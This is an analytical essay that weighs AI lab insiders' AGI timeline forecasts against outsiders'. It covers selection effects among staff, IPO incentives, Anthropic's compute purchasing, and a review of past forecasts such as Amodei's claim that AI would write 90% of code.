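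METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the closest thing to a test of how much weight the inside view deserves. Seeing the data convinced these outsiders that progress had sped up more than they expected, but didn't persuade them to rely on Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity.

### How a lab can fill up with short timelines

Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers have all read the same evidence, and 200 of them expect AGI within five years. A lab that says it is building AGI appeals more to those 200. It hires one in five of them, which is 40 people, and one in fifty of the other 800, which is 16. Of its 56 researchers, 40 (71%) expect AGI within five years, compared with 20% of the original group, even though nobody has learned anything new.

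In a lab where 40 people expect AGI within a few years and 16 doubt it, the believers' share rises from 71% to 83% if half of the doubters get tired of arguing and leave. Colleagues can also persuade one another, so an outsider who hears the same forecast from 40 of them may count 40 independent opinions when there is closer to one.

The 40 may still be right, and they may have joined because they understood the evidence better than the rest. Selection affects critics too, since Rich Sutton's company presumably attracts people who think language models can't learn continually.

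Views within real labs vary more than in the example. In November 2025 Greenblatt wrote, in the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's forecast, that he knew of nobody at the company with timelines as short as those of Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, another co-founder. He thought many of their colleagues expected AGI only somewhat later. The official forecast was therefore early even for a self-selected group.

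Lab employees may forecast early AGI because of what they learn at work, or because people who already expect it soon are more likely to join. One way to separate these effects is to compare the same person's forecasts before and after joining a lab. Erdil's median date for automating remote work moved earlier by about 18 years before he joined DeepMind, and by only about five more years by November 2026. He is only one person and answered slightly different questions each time, but a few dozen such histories would be more informative than another poll of current staff.

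### Money, resignations and calls to slow down

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. That valuation is easier to defend if AI will soon do most office work. Chief executives in other industries have stayed too optimistic for years under similar pressure. Elon Musk, for example, said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away.

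Some insiders have acted against their own interests. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the rush to self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. Someone who only wanted to raise the share price would not have quit and said this, so his resignation is good evidence that he believes the forecast. But he came from the same self-selected group, so it adds little to the evidence that the forecast is right.

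Amodei's September call to slow the whole industry down is also hard to reconcile with a charge of pure salesmanship. But Anthropic has given up little by making it so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's investor filing to mean that it will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless its rivals do too.

In the S-1, Anthropic also warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played it down to sound like a normal company.

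Labs can also have a reason to make progress look slower. Admitting to a dramatic acceleration would bring Anthropic to a threshold in its own safety policy, and METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. The likely direction of any bias therefore depends on the audience, so discounting every insider's statement by the same amount seems wrong.

### Why Anthropic does not buy more computing

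A company's purchases might be better evidence of what it expects than its chief executive's statements. In February 2026 Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was buying computing power more cautiously than some rivals if a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away. Such a system should earn trillions, so the company should want the largest data centres it could get.

Amodei answered that if Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing tenfold a year from about $10 billion at the start of 2026, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He would have to order computing for late 2027 well before knowing whether this had happened. If he ordered $1 trillion worth a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all, and revenue came to $800 billion, he told Patel, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save the company. Fivefold annual growth would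 also bankrupt it. He therefore planned for revenue in the hundreds of billions and accepted that he might have too little computing if demand was higher.

In this answer, he separates his confidence in the technology from his confidence in the revenue. Suppose he gives even odds that the technology arrives in time and, if it does, even odds that the revenue does too. The trillion-dollar order then pays off one time in four. If he were 90% sure of the technology, the order would still pay off only 45% of the time. He can therefore be cautious about buying while being very confident about AI, so outsiders can infer very little about his technical forecast from his caution.

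Patel didn't think slow customers were enough of an explanation. If JPMorgan didn't want to hire the geniuses, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei had already described returns as roughly logarithmic, so that each extra dollar buys less progress. He asked whether $1 trillion a year of computing would be much better for research than $300 billion. Patel replied that it would be if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

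Patel's objection has become harder to dismiss since then. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, as the core business plan in the S-1, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If so, extra computing power would be most valuable when AI systems became good at doing research, whether or not any bank had signed a contract.

Amodei also replied that the industry as a whole is buying roughly what his forecast implies. He estimated that it would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and roughly triple that amount each year, reaching around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

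The first results support his caution. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter and more than in the whole first half of the year. Growth of 45% a quarter is about 4.4-fold a year (1.45⁴), which is very fast for a company of this size but below the fivefold rate at which Amodei said a trillion-dollar order would have been fatal.

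Anthropic has still promised to spend a great deal on computing, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites two estimates of how much. Reuters reported in September that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the computing. MarketWatch later put the total at up to $807 billion, but this includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time.

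A company that expected only a very successful coding product, not AGI, could have made these commitments, even though some large bills come early. The Reuters figure averages about $52 billion a year. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, it would need about $94 billion a year in revenue, 40% more than its third-quarter rate. The payments are uneven, and the early bills include the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

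Patel told Amodei that his plans would suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from producing trillions of dollars of value. Amodei said that was "just not my view", and that he found it hard to see how the industry's revenue would fail to reach trillions before 2030. This revenue forecast will be easier to check than any predicted date for AGI, because revenue is recorded in audited accounts.

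### Insider forecasts that have come due

Few insider forecasts are precise enough to judge right or wrong. The table lists the clearest ones and who judged each.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: in an hour's talk, a model is "basically like a generally well educated human" | August 2023 | August 2025 to August 2026 | Probably right | Nobody, formally |
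| Amodei: "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Right for some teams, wrong for Anthropic as a whole | Amodei says right; Greenblatt says wrong |
| Anthropic: powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | March 2025 | Mid-2027 at the latest | Still open, and behind schedule | Greenblatt has proposed a test |
| OpenAI: an automated AI research intern | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 | Met, on OpenAI's definition | OpenAI |

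Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a model seeming human in an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years". Seeming human in conversation is much easier than doing a job, so this was not a forecast of AGI that he has since pushed back. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, so even a small context window holds all of it and the model doesn't need to remember anything for longer. A determined questioner could probably still expose a 2026 model, but Amodei didn't say otherwise.

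On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months. He didn't say whose code he meant.

If he meant everyone's code, he was far off. Six months after the forecast, The Information asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI had written only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is a poor basis for a grade, but the gap is so wide that a modest error in the estimate wouldn't change the conclusion.

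The more generous reading is that he meant Anthropic. In October 2025 he said the forecast was "absolutely true" there and at some of its customers, then added "on many teams" when his interviewer pressed him. Greenblatt concluded in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that a minority of teams had reached 90%. He estimated that the company's average was about 50% of merged code, meaning code added to a shared codebase. Some of his evidence came from private conversations with employees, which readers can't check.

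Greenblatt took Amodei's forecast to mean a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. He guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. A forecast scores one bit better than another if it gives the actual outcome twice the probability, so Greenblatt would have put the chance of a miss slightly above 70%. One result like this doesn't show that Amodei is a bad forecaster.

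The forecast then came closer to being true. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all his code for more than two months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May. Both figures come from Anthropic itself. If they are accurate, Amodei correctly predicted where coding was heading but misjudged how soon the whole company would get there.

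Greenblatt expected Amodei's forecast about code to take nine to 15 months to come true, two to three times as long as the 4.5-month midpoint of Amodei's range. Stretching Amodei's "one to three years" for a country of geniuses in the same way would give two to ten years from February 2026. One forecast about code is a weak basis for correcting another about AGI, but the stretched range happens to end at the same point as Amodei's own 90% forecast.

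The episode also shows why the exact claim matters. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Amodei later told Patel that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion". Greenblatt concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, although he believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models.

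Anthropic has forecast powerful AI by early 2027 in statements of varying strength. In March 2025 it wrote on its website that "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay says only that they could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In its recommendations to the US government, Anthropic wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". People judging the forecast in 2027 can therefore choose the mildest or strongest version, depending on whether they want to defend or criticize it.

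Greenblatt proposed treating the forecast as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate nearly all AI research, most remote office jobs, or the remote part of scientific research at a typical company. In November 2025 he gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. For it to come true, he estimated, AI would have to usually complete two-week engineering tasks inside the company by June 2026 and tasks of many months by September, then fully automate research engineering in December.

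That schedule is Greenblatt's reconstruction, not Anthropic's own. He suggested checking it against METR's results by halving the 50% time horizon. By that measure, the best models were at about six hours in February 2026, close to the schedule's one day for March. In November they were at about 20 hours, while the schedule had them at many months. Amodei had already given Patel a looser forecast in February, but he presented it as consistent with the earlier date rather than as a correction.

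When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, introduced the company's research goals, he said of the dates, "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". One goal was a research intern, which OpenAI defines as a system that, directed by people, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached this goal on time.

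OpenAI met its goal only on a generous reading. In October, its agents were still failing most of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks, and Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful ones needed a person to step in. The claim could still be fair if "well-defined" excludes most of what researchers ask for. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result, so an outside evaluator would need to repeat the measurement before the result could count as strong evidence for the company's 2028 target.

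### How outsiders have done

People outside the labs have mostly made the opposite mistake, expecting slower progress than occurred. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to manage simple Python programs by 2025, but models could probably already write them at the time of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Ajeya Cotra raised her forecast for METR's time horizon within about two months of making it.

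Greenblatt is a useful case because he wrote down numbers and later explained his mistakes. In November 2025 he extended METR's time-horizon trend and expected the best models at the end of 2026 to reach 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%. Models reached both by May. He was sceptical of Anthropic's date, giving it a 6% chance, and he was right that progress would fall short of it, but progress was also well ahead of his own forecast.

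In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, he explained what he had missed. He had expected the time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. On such tasks, AI can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until they pass, so a single error rarely ruins the project. In two of his own large software projects, AI did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work after he spent an hour or two on instructions.

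This made him raise his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He didn't raise it further because he also found that AI's judgement was often poor and was improving much more slowly than its ability to act as an agent.

Outsiders' opinions have also changed less steadily than the technology. According to 80,000 Hours, short timelines became popular after the first reasoning models in late 2024 and early 2025, lost favour later in 2025 and came back in early 2026, while AI kept getting a bit more useful every month. A forecaster who followed the general mood would have changed direction twice without much reason.

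The insiders' record is too short to justify discounting their forecasts by a fixed amount, and the outsiders' record doesn't justify treating their forecasts as the neutral standard. Greenblatt has asked the labs for forecasts that are easier to judge, covering the next three to 12 months with clear criteria, such as which engineering tasks AI will do alone and how much it will speed up the company's engineers. Seeing an unreleased model also helps most with forecasts over that period.
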